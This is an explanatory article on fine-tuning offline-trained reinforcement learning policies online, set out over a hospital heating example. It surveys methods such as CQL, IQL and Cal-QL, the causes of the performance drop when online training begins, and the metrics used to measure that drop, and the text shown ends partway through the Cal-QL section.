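# Fine-tuning offline-trained reinforcement learning policies online, and relaxing their conservatism safely

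## What does it mean to fine-tune an offline-trained policy online?

Offline-to-online reinforcement learning trains a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, in two phases. In the offline phase, an algorithm trains the policy on a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. In the online phase, which researchers usually call fine-tuning, the policy starts to act, and the algorithm keeps training it on the data its actions produce. This approach suits robotics, building control, clinical decisions and other settings where records are plentiful and trial and error is risky.

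*Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation* (Wang, White and White, 2025) describes one such setting, the heating and cooling of a hospital. The existing controls keep patients and staff comfortable but probably waste energy. A policy trained on the building's logs could start from that competent behavior and then learn to provide the same comfort with less energy, but it must not let the wards get cold while it learns.

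### Rewards, values and bootstrapping

Suppose the hospital's controller makes one decision a minute. The *state* is everything it can observe, such as the temperature of each ward, the temperature outside and the time of day. The *action* is a setting for the boiler and the fans. A minute later the building is in a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, which is a single number, such as minus the energy used, less a penalty for any ward outside the comfortable range. As Levine, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the reward defines what the agent should do, and the algorithm has to find out how. If the penalty is too small, training will favor a policy that lets a ward get too cold whenever the fuel saved outweighs the penalty.

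The *return* is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

Most methods in this field use a *Q-function*, Q(s, a), which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The true Q-function is unknown in a setting such as a hospital, so a neural network, the *critic*, learns to estimate it. A second network, the *actor*, learns to choose actions with high estimated values. Training alternates between updating the critic's estimates for the current actor and shifting the actor toward the actions with the highest new estimates.

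The critic learns from single transitions. Each one records a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state s′. From these the algorithm computes the *Bellman target*

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot|s'),$$

and moves Q(s, a) toward it. Say the controller turns the boiler down at three in the morning and receives a reward of −2. The critic currently gives a value of −10 to the action that the actor would take next. With γ at 0.9, the target is −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11. Updating one estimate toward a target that contains another estimate is called *bootstrapping*. It saves the algorithm from waiting until morning to learn whether turning the boiler down was wise, but it also means that an error in one estimate spreads to others.

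The algorithm stores transitions in a *replay buffer* and draws random batches from it, so one minute of experience can be used in many updates. In online training the current policy keeps adding to the buffer, whereas in offline training the buffer holds a fixed dataset that some *behavior policy* collected beforehand. For the hospital, the behavior policy would be the old thermostat logic mixed with years of adjustments by the maintenance staff.

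### Why offline training needs pessimism

The next action a′ in the Bellman target comes from the actor, not the log. This causes most of the trouble in offline training. Suppose nobody ever shut the boiler off completely on a frosty night, so the log has no example of it. The critic still outputs a value for that action, because a neural network outputs a number for any input. The true value might be −50 and the estimate −1. If the actor selects the shutdown as its next action, the target in the example above becomes −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9, and the critic learns to rate turning the boiler down at three in the morning very highly.

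Such errors do not average out, because the algorithm trains the actor to choose actions with high estimated values, which steers it toward the most overestimated ones. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary online training corrects these errors because the agent tries the overrated action, observes the poor result, and lowers its estimate. Offline training can't make this correction because it only uses logged data.

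Offline algorithms therefore build in *pessimism*, or conservatism: they deliberately give low value to actions that the data do not cover, or keep the policy away from them. The method of Kumar and colleagues, conservative Q-learning (CQL), does this inside the critic's training loss:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}[\bar Q(s',a')])\big)^2\Big]$$

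D is the dataset, and Q̄ is a slightly delayed copy of the critic that keeps the targets stable. The last term is the usual squared difference between the critic's estimate and its Bellman target. The bracketed term after α adds the pessimism. Its first part lowers the values of actions the current policy would choose, and its second part raises the values of actions in D. The two parts cancel if the policy chooses the same actions as those in D. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the data, and α sets its strength. A common variant replaces the first part with a soft maximum over all actions, log Σ exp Q(s, a), which lowers the highest-valued action the most.

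Kumar and colleagues prove that, with this loss and a large enough α, the policy's estimated value at each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so the estimate for a single action may still be too high. They also show that the required α falls as the data grow, and that a tiny α is enough with unlimited data. This is a theoretical reason to relax pessimism once online data start to arrive.

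Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids the problem by never evaluating an action outside the dataset. It learns a state value V(s) by minimizing a lopsided squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

With τ at 0.9, a recorded action that did better than V(s) counts nine times as much as one that did worse, so V(s) settles near the value of the better actions in the log. The critic then trains toward r + γV(s′), which involves no action from outside the log, and the policy learns by copying recorded actions, giving more weight to the good ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes more generally that offline training can improve on its data without explicitly maximizing over actions the data don't support.

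TD3 with behavior cloning (TD3+BC), which Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Gu proposed in 2021, leaves the critic alone and restrains the actor. TD3 is a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques or valve positions, and behavior cloning means plain imitation of recorded actions. The actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big],$$

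that is, a high estimated value minus the squared distance from what the log shows in the same state, with λ setting the balance.

Fine-tuning has to undo different things depending on where the offline method applies its pessimism. CQL produces a critic whose values have been pushed down. TD3+BC produces an actor whose training objective still pulls it toward old behavior, and IQL's actor can only reweight actions already in the buffer.

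### Why training continues online

Offline training cannot go far beyond its data. If the logs contain no example of a really efficient heating pattern, the algorithm may never find one because it cannot explore. The logs may also come from mediocre operators or cover only mild winters.

Compounding mistakes are another reason to train on the states a policy itself visits. Levine and colleagues restate a result on imitation for a policy that learns from perfect action labels on the recorded states and errs there with probability ε. Over an episode of H steps, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes grows as H²ε, because one mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where the policy keeps making more. If the trainers can also collect and label the states that the policy visits, the bound grows only as Hε. For sixty decisions and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 3.6 against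 0.06, ignoring a constant. These are worst cases, and a reward signal gives less guidance than perfect labels, but the bounds suggest how much this extra data can help.

The right amount of pessimism may also depend on conditions that nobody knows until the policy is running. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several policies trained offline on the same data with different degrees of pessimism. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the data, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the dynamics and the rewards.

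The best evidence for training offline first is a comparison on eleven simulated robot tasks in *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023). On these tasks, offline training followed by online fine-tuning did far better than online learning without an offline phase, given the same number of online steps. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used online algorithm, averaged 4 points out of 100 when it learned from scratch, and 23 when it also had the offline data in its replay buffer. CQL scored 42 after offline training and 71 after fine-tuning, and IQL went from 50 to 69.

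But the online phase takes place in the real world. Patients are in the wards while the hospital's policy learns, and bad control leaves their rooms cold, however well the policy performs later. Performance often falls just after online training begins. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *ANCHOR* about healthcare and robotics, where an early collapse can mean unsafe or harmful decisions during deployment. Wang and colleagues add a practical problem that research papers tend to overlook. Many algorithms need their settings tuned, and researchers tune them by running the whole online phase repeatedly. In a hospital, each of those runs would be another learning period with people in the building.

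In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) gave an early, clear statement of the problem. They tested existing algorithms on a simulated running robot, using a dataset of 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker runs. SAC with the dataset in its buffer learned about as slowly as SAC without it. When they pretrained SAC's actor to imitate the data, performance still dipped at the start of online training, and the agent then did about as well as one trained from scratch. BEAR, an offline method that holds the policy close to an estimated behavior policy, started much higher but then improved very slowly, and loosening its constraint brought the dip back.

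Nair and colleagues traced BEAR's slowness to its model of the behavior policy, which fitted the data less and less well as new transitions came in. Their own algorithm, advantage weighted actor-critic (AWAC), uses no such model. It trains the actor to copy both old and new actions from the buffer, weighting each by exp(A(s, a)/λ), where the advantage A(s, a) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The actor therefore copies mainly the better actions, which keeps the policy near the data without an explicit constraint. AWAC learned to open a drawer, turn a valve and reposition an object on real robots. It did less well in a later comparison by Nakamoto and colleagues, where its average score rose only from 16 to 20 and it scored zero on every maze task before and after fine-tuning. The dilemma the AWAC paper described, that loose constraints lead to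 a dip in performance and tight ones to slow learning, is still the central one.

### The standard test tasks

Nearly all the evidence comes from a few simulated benchmarks, most of them with datasets from a public collection called D4RL.

- **AntMaze**: a four-legged robot must walk through a maze to a goal, and it receives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing before that.
- **FrankaKitchen**: a robot arm must complete four jobs in a kitchen within one episode, with a reward of 1 for each.
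- **Adroit**: a five-fingered hand must turn a pen, open a door or move a ball, starting from a narrow dataset of 25 human demonstrations and additional runs by a policy that imitates people.
- **MuJoCo locomotion**: simulated bodies called HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d must run forward, with datasets graded by the skill of the policy that collected them.

A drop in performance in any of these simulations wastes only computing time. The simulations can show how often and how far performance drops, but a reader has to judge separately what a drop of that size would mean in a real building or clinic.

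### Measuring the transition

In an example with invented figures, two fine-tuning methods for the hospital, A and B, start from the same pretrained policy. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the best achievable control.

| Online steps | 0 | 50K | 100K | 150K | 200K | 250K | 300K | 350K | 400K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
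| Method B | 60 | 54 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

*Final performance* is the average score near the end of training. Cho and colleagues use the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps, which gives 90 for both methods. Wang and colleagues use the last tenth of fine-tuning and report the gain relative to the starting score, which is (90 − 60)/60, or 50 percent, for both methods. The methods would look equal in a paper that reported only final performance.

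*Cumulative regret* adds up the shortfall from the best possible policy over the whole online phase:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi_k}(s)\big],$$

where V* is the value of the best policy, π_k is the policy in round k, and s is a starting state. Nakamoto and colleagues report the average per step, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. For method A the shortfalls at the eight measurements after the start are 80, 70, 50, 30, 20, 10, 10 and 10. They sum to 280, an average of 35 points, so the regret is 0.35. For method B the sum is 200 and the regret 0.25.

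The *relative worst drop*, from Wang and colleagues, compares the lowest online score with the pretrained policy's score p₀:

$$\frac{\min(p_1, p_2, \dots) - p_0}{p_0}$$

Method A's relative change is (20 − 60)/60, a loss of 67 percent, and method B's is (54 − 60)/60, a loss of 10 percent. Cho and colleagues measure the *drop within the first 100,000 steps* in points, from the initial score to the lowest score in that window, which gives 40 points for A and 6 for B.

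At one decision a minute, 100,000 steps take about ten weeks. Under Method A, the hospital would run worse than under the pretrained policy for about four months, and far worse for much of that time. Under Method B, it would run slightly below its starting level for up to ten weeks. By the following autumn, the two methods would perform about equally well.

Published results show the same pattern, though less cleanly. On the Adroit door task in the comparison by Nakamoto and colleagues, CQL and IQL both finished at 88, with regrets of 0.36 and 0.25. Part of that gap arises because CQL began fine-tuning at 22 and IQL at 41. Hybrid RL, which had no offline training phase and only mixed the offline data into its online training, also finished at 88, with a regret of 0.35. Over the whole online phase, CQL's offline training gave it almost no benefit on this task.

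Each measure can mislead on its own. Regret barely registers a brief collapse. If one of eight evaluations scores 20 instead of 60, regret rises by only 0.05. The worst drop captures that low score but not how long the trouble lasted, and when scores are noisy it may reflect a single unlucky episode. The 100,000-step window misses any later collapse. A drop can also be small because the pretrained policy was already weak, as it was on the door task, where Cho and colleagues found a less pronounced fall.

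One kind of harm doesn't show up in any of these numbers. The hospital's score combines energy and comfort, so a controller could let one ward freeze and save enough fuel to offset the comfort penalty, with no dip in the score. To catch this, someone has to count the cold hours separately and set a limit on them.

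## Why does performance fall when online training begins?

The policies that get worse were often performing well before online training began. Wang and colleagues trained policies for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d on datasets of three different qualities, using InAC, an offline algorithm that learns only from actions the data cover. They then fine-tuned each policy with SAC in the same environment, with the same rewards, so only the learning algorithm and the source of its data changed. In Hopper and Walker2d, every policy dropped to a near-random level before it recovered. In HalfCheetah, the better policies lost more.

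Researchers have proposed several causes, mostly faults in the critic but also some in the actor. More than one may contribute to the drop in the same run.

### Unlearning and forgetting

Agents don't always recover from the drop. In *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) use *unlearning* for a drop at the start of fine-tuning that the agent may later recover from, and *forgetting* for damage so severe that online training can hardly restore the pretrained skill.

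Zhou and colleagues observed both on kitchen-partial, a version of FrankaKitchen with some incomplete demonstrations. They discarded the offline data once fine-tuning began, so the algorithms trained only on new experience. CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0 percent success and did not recover. Cal-QL, a variant of CQL with corrected values, also fell and then recovered, though it struggled to exceed its pretrained score. When they kept the offline data in the training batches, all three algorithms worked as intended.

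Whether a drop counts as forgetting depends partly on the details of training and on how long fine-tuning runs. Cho and colleagues also fine-tuned on kitchen-partial without the offline data, using larger batches, ten critics and normalized network layers. CQL again lost all of its 70 percent success within the first 100,000 steps, but it recovered to 44 percent by step 400,000. IQL started at 30 percent, lost 18 points and finished at 40 percent. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports a slower recovery. Fine-tuning with IQL lowered the score in most of its MuJoCo tests. In a Hopper run extended to a million steps, the score fell steeply, then recovered and ended above its starting level.

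Recovery can also be quick. In 24 runs of the method in *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, the median run regained its starting score after 12,000 steps, and every run did so within 38,000. But a hospital controller that makes one decision a minute would take about eight days to reach 12,000 steps and almost four weeks to reach 38,000, so even this mild unlearning could be unacceptable there.

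### Values on the wrong scale

Suppose a state offers two actions, a good one that returns 8 and a bad one that returns 1. Pessimistic training has left the estimated returns at −2 for the good action and −4 for the bad one, which is lower because the data do not cover it. Both estimates are far too low, but they are in the right order, so the pretrained policy takes the good action and collects 8.

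Then the agent tries the bad action while exploring online. It returns 1, and the critic moves its estimate halfway there, from −4 to −1.5. The bad action now has the higher estimate, so the actor shifts to it and the return falls from 8 to 1. The policy has become worse even though the critic has become more accurate. Performance recovers once the agent tries the good action again and observes a return of 8. The critic moves that action's estimate halfway to 8, from −2 to 3, and the bad action's estimate can never rise above 1. The dip would not have happened if the good action's estimate had started above 1. Cal-QL builds on this idea.

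The dip also depends on which action's estimate the critic corrects first. If the agent repeats the good action a few times before exploring, that action's estimate will rise above any level the bad action's estimate can reach. But a robot with continuous actions rarely repeats an action exactly, and it passes through thousands of states, so in some of them the critic may well correct the bad action's estimate first.

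Nakamoto and colleagues proposed this explanation after watching CQL on a simulated task. A robot arm used camera images to pick up and place an object with a distracting object nearby, and it received a reward only for success. CQL, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC all reached about half of the maximum return in offline training. Once fine-tuning began, IQL, TD3+BC and AWAC improved slowly, while CQL's performance fell and took a large part of the online phase to recover. During offline training, CQL's average value estimate on the dataset had been far below the true returns. This estimate jumped when fine-tuning started, and the policy recovered while the values moved to the true range.

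The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A recovering policy earns higher returns, so a critic that tracks it would raise its values whatever caused the drop. The explanation also cannot cover every case, because policies pretrained with IQL and InAC can collapse too, even though those methods do not push values down as CQL does.

### Bootstrap error on unfamiliar states

A critic can also be wrong about states and actions missing from the dataset. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2021) trace the collapse to this kind of error. When the pretrained policy encounters such states and actions online, the critic's value estimates for them are unreliable. Bootstrapping spreads the errors to the estimates for earlier actions, and training the actor on these distorted estimates makes the policy worse.

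Lee and colleagues tested whether the data change by training a network on recordings of a HalfCheetah moving at random, so that it could estimate how likely any state and action were under those recordings. They then applied it to the experience of a CQL agent that had learned from the same recordings, and found a clear difference between the two sets of data. Successful offline training makes such a shift more likely, because CQL can learn to run from random movements, and a running robot gets into states that one moving at random never reaches. Narrow datasets add to the risk because even a small change in behavior takes the agent outside the recorded data. This may be one reason why the performance of policies that Wang and colleagues trained on expert data fell so far, though these policies also started at a higher level and so had further to fall.

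An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how the shift can reduce performance. They trained a HalfCheetah policy with CQL on medium-quality data, then fine-tuned it with SAC. When the training batches contained only new data, the return dropped from about 4,500 to below 3,000. When the batches mixed old and new data at random, the return held steady at first but then improved slowly.

The other experiment kept the policy the same and compared two critics, one from CQL and one from fitted Q evaluation, which estimates the values of a given policy without pessimism. On the random dataset, which covers the possible actions well, the choice of critic made little difference. On a dataset from more skilled policies, the agent with the non-pessimistic critic lost the good policy, and its average return fell to zero at one point. Lee and colleagues explain that the states an agent meets early in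 fine-tuning differ only slightly from recorded ones, so a pessimistic critic still gives low values to unfamiliar actions and keeps the actor close to familiar ones.

This appears to conflict with the wrong-scale explanation, in which pessimism causes the dip, because pessimism prevented a dip in these runs. Both findings can hold if the critic's overestimates and underestimates can each hurt performance, and Wang and colleagues have evidence that both do.

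### The downward spiral

Pessimistic values can also spread to earlier states. In the boiler example, a reward of −2 and a next action worth −10 gave a target of −11. Suppose the pretrained controller now heats the wards in a new pattern, and the building reaches a state that is not in the log. The next action there is still worth −10, but the pessimistic critic outputs −40, so the target becomes −2 + 0.9 × (−40) = −38. Once the critic has learned that value, the target for the transition a minute earlier becomes −2 + 0.9 × (−38) = −36.2, when it should be −11.9.

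Zhou and colleagues call this a *downward spiral*. In their account, the first online transitions bootstrap from actions whose values pretraining has lowered, so the newly visited states also get low values. If CQL or Cal-QL keeps running online, its penalty lowers the values of untried actions further, and a few new episodes cannot offset it. Values in the spiral therefore fall even lower at first, whereas in the wrong-scale example they rise from a level that was too low.

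Zhou and colleagues plotted the critic's values on the kitchen tasks and found that they fell sharply, as predicted, in CQL, Cal-QL and IQL. By the time the critic recovered, the policy had already lost its skill. They also fine-tuned Cal-QL on kitchen-partial with offline data making up 0, 5, 10 or 25 percent of each batch. The less offline data they kept, the further the critic's values on that data diverged and the larger its errors there grew, where error is the gap between an estimate and its Bellman target. Errors on the new data stayed small in every run, so monitoring those alone would not have revealed the problem.

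*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found the same pattern across 63 settings. It traces failures to diverging values and exploding errors on the offline data.

The account fits CQL better than IQL. IQL's offline training doesn't lower the values of unseen actions, so it is less clear why its values should also fall sharply. Its targets do depend on state values, which are guesses at new states, so the fall would be ordinary bootstrap error.

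### Overestimates in states the data never covered

Wang and colleagues suspect the opposite error. They illustrate it with a two-state environment, to which I have added invented numbers. In state s₀, the best action is a₀, which returns 5. Action a₁ leads to state s₁, where every action returns 0. The critic's value for taking a₁ in s₁ happens to be initialized at 20, and offline training never corrects it because the dataset contains no visit to s₁. The error does no harm yet, since the critic has correctly learned that a₀ is worth 5 in s₀ and the pretrained policy takes it.

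Online, the agent eventually explores a₁ and arrives in s₁. With γ = 0.9, the target for a₁ in s₀ is 0.9 × 20 = 18, well above 5. The actor switches to a₁, and the agent keeps returning to s₁ until it has tried the overrated action there often enough to bring its value down. Then it relearns that a₀ is best. In the meantime, the return falls from 5 to 0, although exploration itself caused only one bad step.

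CQL's penalty doesn't rule this out. Kumar and colleagues apply the penalty to unseen actions in recorded states, because offline training evaluates the critic on unseen actions but never on unseen states. Once the agent begins acting online, the targets also depend on unseen states.

To test whether fine-tuning shifts policies toward overrated actions, Wang and colleagues saved the critic that InAC had learned offline. They then fine-tuned the policy with SAC for 10,000 steps, by which point its performance had usually dropped. They used the saved critic to rate the old and new policies' actions in 1,000 states sampled from the expert dataset. SAC had moved the policy toward actions that the saved critic rated higher but that InAC had not chosen. InAC avoids actions outside the data, so these were probably unfamiliar actions with inflated values. Policies that continued training with InAC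 showed little of this shift.

This is good evidence of inflated values for unfamiliar actions in familiar states. The measurement did not include unfamiliar states, which are the subject of the two-state example.

### How values can be too low and too high

Underestimation and overestimation can lead to the same mistake, because the actor only compares estimates with each other. In the wrong-scale example, the good action's estimate of −2 is 10 below its true value, and the bad action's estimate of −1.5 is 2.5 below. Both estimates are too low, but the actor picks the bad action because its value is underestimated by less.

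The two errors can also occur in different states. A CQL critic assigns low values to unseen actions near the data, but may assign arbitrary values in states further away. Lee and colleagues expect its pessimism to carry over to new states that resemble old ones. That protection should weaken as the agent reaches less similar states, where the two-state problem can appear. The offline algorithm also matters, because CQL lowers the critic's values, while InAC leaves inflated values in the critic and stops the actor from using them. Switching from InAC to SAC removes that restraint, so the actor can choose the overvalued actions.

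Wang and colleagues tested how much pessimism helps by training several critics and using the lowest of their estimates in each target. With ten critics, performance in HalfCheetah and Walker2d dropped quickly and did not return to its starting level within 700,000 steps. With two, it also dropped severely, but the agent then learned faster and reached a better policy. The ten critics had produced values that were far too pessimistic in these two environments. In Hopper, where the values stayed in a reasonable range, more critics helped. They then compared each critic's values with the returns that the pretrained policy earned. Fine-tuning went best when the values were close to those returns, and worse when they were too high or too low.

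### Drift of the actor and lost skills

Performance could fall even with a perfect critic, because the actor is a single neural network with shared weights. An update that improves its actions in one state also changes its actions in others. If the agent does not visit those states early in fine-tuning, no new data will correct the change.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) divides the states of a task into CLOSE, which the agent reaches right away, and FAR, which it reaches only after getting through CLOSE. Training on CLOSE can ruin the policy on FAR before the agent gets there. Similarly, a hospital controller that starts online training in April could lose its ability to handle frost long before November.

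They describe two situations in which this happens. In a *state coverage gap*, the pretrained policy is good on FAR but has never learned CLOSE. In an *imperfect cloning gap*, the policy is decent on both, but small errors keep it from reaching FAR often. The second situation better matches offline pretraining, because a policy learned from a fixed dataset usually contains such errors.

Wołczyk and colleagues illustrate a cloning gap with NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. A policy trained on 115 billion recorded transitions to imitate a rule-based program scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it never recovered. When they added a penalty for departing from the pretrained policy's choices, the score rose to over 10,000. They also started episodes on deeper levels to measure skills the agent was not using, and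 found that those skills declined rapidly under ordinary fine-tuning.

Researchers found the coverage gap in a robot task with four stages: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall and push an object around a wall. The pretrained policy could do only the last two. Ordinary fine-tuning did no better than training from scratch. When they also trained the actor to reproduce the pretrained policy's actions on stored states from the later stages, the robot completed all four 80 percent of the time.

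The penalty that worked best in NetHack applied to the states the agent was currently visiting. It failed completely on the robot task because it also pulled the actor toward the pretrained policy's useless actions in the first two stages.

These experiments show that a policy can lose its skills even if it was trained without pessimistic value estimates. The NetHack policy had none, because it was trained purely by imitation. Wołczyk and colleagues protected only the actor and left the critic's weights free to change, which suggests that much of the lost skill was in the actor. The robot task differs from the usual offline-to-online setting in that its pretrained policy had never learned the opening stages.

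Losing old behavior is not always harmful. The AntMaze recordings cover almost the whole maze, but the online task has a single goal, so an agent can forget how to reach the other corners without doing worse. Zhou and colleagues, who developed WSRL, measured how far policies moved from their pretrained versions, using the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities. All the policies they tested moved away on the offline data. On states the agent visited online, CQL and Cal-QL moved far, while WSRL moved only slightly and recovered from its performance dip much faster.

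### A valley between two good policies

*SMAC* (De Lara and Shkurti, 2026) offers another explanation, based on how expected return varies with the network's weights. Offline training ends at one peak in return, the best online policies are at another, and fine-tuning has to pass through weights with lower return to get from one to the other.

They blended the weights from the end of pretraining with those from the end of fine-tuning with SAC, in varying proportions, and measured each blend's performance. On kitchen-partial and the Adroit door task, the blends did worse than the pretrained policy for every existing offline method they tried, and performance dipped during fine-tuning. On Hopper, performance rose steadily as the blend shifted toward the fine-tuned weights for three of the four methods, including their own, and those three showed no dip during fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues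 found something similar with near-optimal starting policies. A 70:30 blend of two good policies performed close to random.

De Lara and Shkurti acknowledge that training is unlikely to follow a straight line, so the agent may not pass through the blends they tested. They also projected the actual training paths onto two dimensions, and the paths ran through regions of low return, but such projections distort distances. The valley also doesn't explain why the updates move the agent into it. An actor follows the critic's estimates rather than the true return, so it would be unlikely to enter a valley unless those estimates were wrong there.

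One of their results suggests that missing coverage is not the only cause. They generated datasets of increasing size with a policy that succeeded 70 percent of the time. Even when a dataset was large enough for offline training to find an optimal policy, fine-tuning quickly undid it, so more data of the same kind doesn't remove the problem.

### Testing the causes against each other

In tests on six tasks by Zhou and colleagues, training the critic alone at first postponed the fall in performance but did not prevent it. They froze the policy for the first 10,000 or 30,000 steps of fine-tuning and updated only the critic, which should have helped if the critic only needed time to adjust to the true returns. Performance held while the policy was frozen and dipped once policy updates began.

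This counts against the simplest version of the wrong-scale explanation. It is weaker evidence about inflated values, because a frozen policy keeps producing the same familiar behavior and the critic gets little chance to learn about the actions the actor will try once it is released. Zhou and colleagues regard the result as expected, because the actor still has to adapt to a changed critic and to new states.

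Another possibility is that the critic changes too fast. Cho and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the critic's usual training loss, L_TD:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_{TD}(\theta) + \alpha_{KL}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(Q_{\text{offline}}(s,\cdot))\,\big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(Q_{\text{online}}(s,\cdot))\big)\Big]$$

The softmax turns a critic's values for the actions in a state into probabilities, with higher values getting higher probabilities. The KL divergence measures how much the online critic's probabilities differ from the offline critic's, and α_KL sets the weight of the penalty. A larger α_KL slowed the critic's change on four tasks, but the collapse persisted, so rapid change in the critic is not enough to explain it. Errors in the critic could still explain the collapse, because a penalty that keeps the critic near its offline state also preserves any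 errors it already had.

Cho and colleagues looked for those errors directly by counting the states in which the current critic assigned the new policy's action a higher value than the pretrained policy's, but the critic at the end of training assigned it a lower one. Both the wrong-scale and the overestimation accounts predict that such errors accumulate before a collapse. On some tasks the count rose without a collapse, and on others performance collapsed without a clear rise in the count. The size of the critic's updates was no better a predictor. However, the test relies on the final critic to determine which action was better. CQL ended training on kitchen-partial with a worse policy than it started with, so its final critic may be unreliable. The test also used only three runs per task.

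Other experiments rule out more ordinary explanations. Cho and colleagues varied the batch size, the learning rates, the width and normalization of the networks and the length of pretraining, but none of these changes consistently prevented the collapse. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) examines whether the optimizer is at fault. Adam, the standard algorithm for updating network weights, keeps running averages of past updates, which reflect the old data after pretraining. Resetting these averages did not rescue any of six collapsing setups. In all six, the policy kept imitating the actions in its training data after the researchers discarded the offline data, so it was imitating only its own recent experience. The paper attributes the collapse mainly to this imitation.

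Cho and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, holds the actor near the pretrained policy during early fine-tuning. This reduced the collapse where their penalty on the critic had not, which makes actor drift a likely cause. Critic errors could still contribute, because an actor that stays close to the pretrained policy also stays among states where the critic's values are more reliable. Cho and colleagues explain the benefit this way and leave separating the two causes to future work.

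Some of the drop may be unavoidable. Zhou and colleagues argue that no method that discards the offline data can prevent an initial decline in every environment, because in some tasks a tiny change in action can turn success into failure. In the Adroit pen task, for instance, the reward is 1 if the hand turns the pen to the target position and 0 otherwise. A slightly different grip could take a policy from frequent success to frequent failure, even though its weights have barely changed and a little more training would restore its performance.

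## Can pessimistic value estimates be corrected before online learning starts?

If low value estimates lead an agent to abandon a good policy, raising them before fine-tuning should prevent the drop in performance. Switching off the pessimism when the agent goes online does not prevent it. In Nakamoto and colleagues' comparison, agents pretrained with CQL and then fine-tuned with ordinary SAC on a mixture of old and new data fell from an average score of 42 to 29, while agents that kept CQL's penalty improved. The penalty has already affected the critic's weights when fine-tuning starts, so a remedy has to change the value estimates.

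### A floor under the estimates

Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) keeps CQL's penalty but stops it from pushing values below a floor. The floor is the value of a *reference policy* μ, whose true value has to be easy to estimate. Nakamoto and colleagues call the critic of a policy π *calibrated* with respect to μ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] \;\ge\; V^{\mu}(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ in } D.$$

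The critic's average value for the actions the learned policy π would choose must be at least as high as the return a reference policy μ would earn from the same state. CQL's pessimism keeps that average below the true value of π, so the average falls between the value of μ and the value of π. Both conditions can hold only if μ is no better than π. The behavior policy is a convenient choice for μ because offline training should improve on it and the log contains its returns.

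Cal-QL changes one term of CQL's penalty, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)].$$

The effect is easiest to see in the gradient with respect to the critic's weights θ:

$$\nabla_\theta \max\big(Q_\theta(s,a), V^\mu(s)\big) = \begin{cases} \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a) & \text{if } Q_\theta(s,a) > V^\mu(s)\\ 0 & \text{if } Q_\theta(s,a) < V^\mu(s)\end{cases}$$

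When the critic's estimate is above the floor, V^μ(s), training lowers it exactly as CQL would. When the estimate is below the floor, the maximum equals V^μ(s), which does not depend on the critic's weights, so this term stops lowering the estimate. The term does not raise estimates that are already too low. Only the Bellman error and the second half of the penalty, which raises the values of recorded actions, can do that.

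If every state and action has its own table entry and α is large enough, the estimates end up at or above the floor. This isn't guaranteed with a neural network, because lowering one estimate can also lower others. In experiments, Nakamoto and colleagues found that the condition held on average over the states in the dataset.

The reference value of a recorded state is the sum of discounted rewards from that state to the end of the episode. If the last three rewards in an episode are −2, −3 and −1, and γ is 0.9, the reference value at the first of these steps is −2 + 0.9 × (−3) + 0.81 × (−1) = −5.51. The calculation involves no bootstrapping, so errors in the critic cannot affect it.

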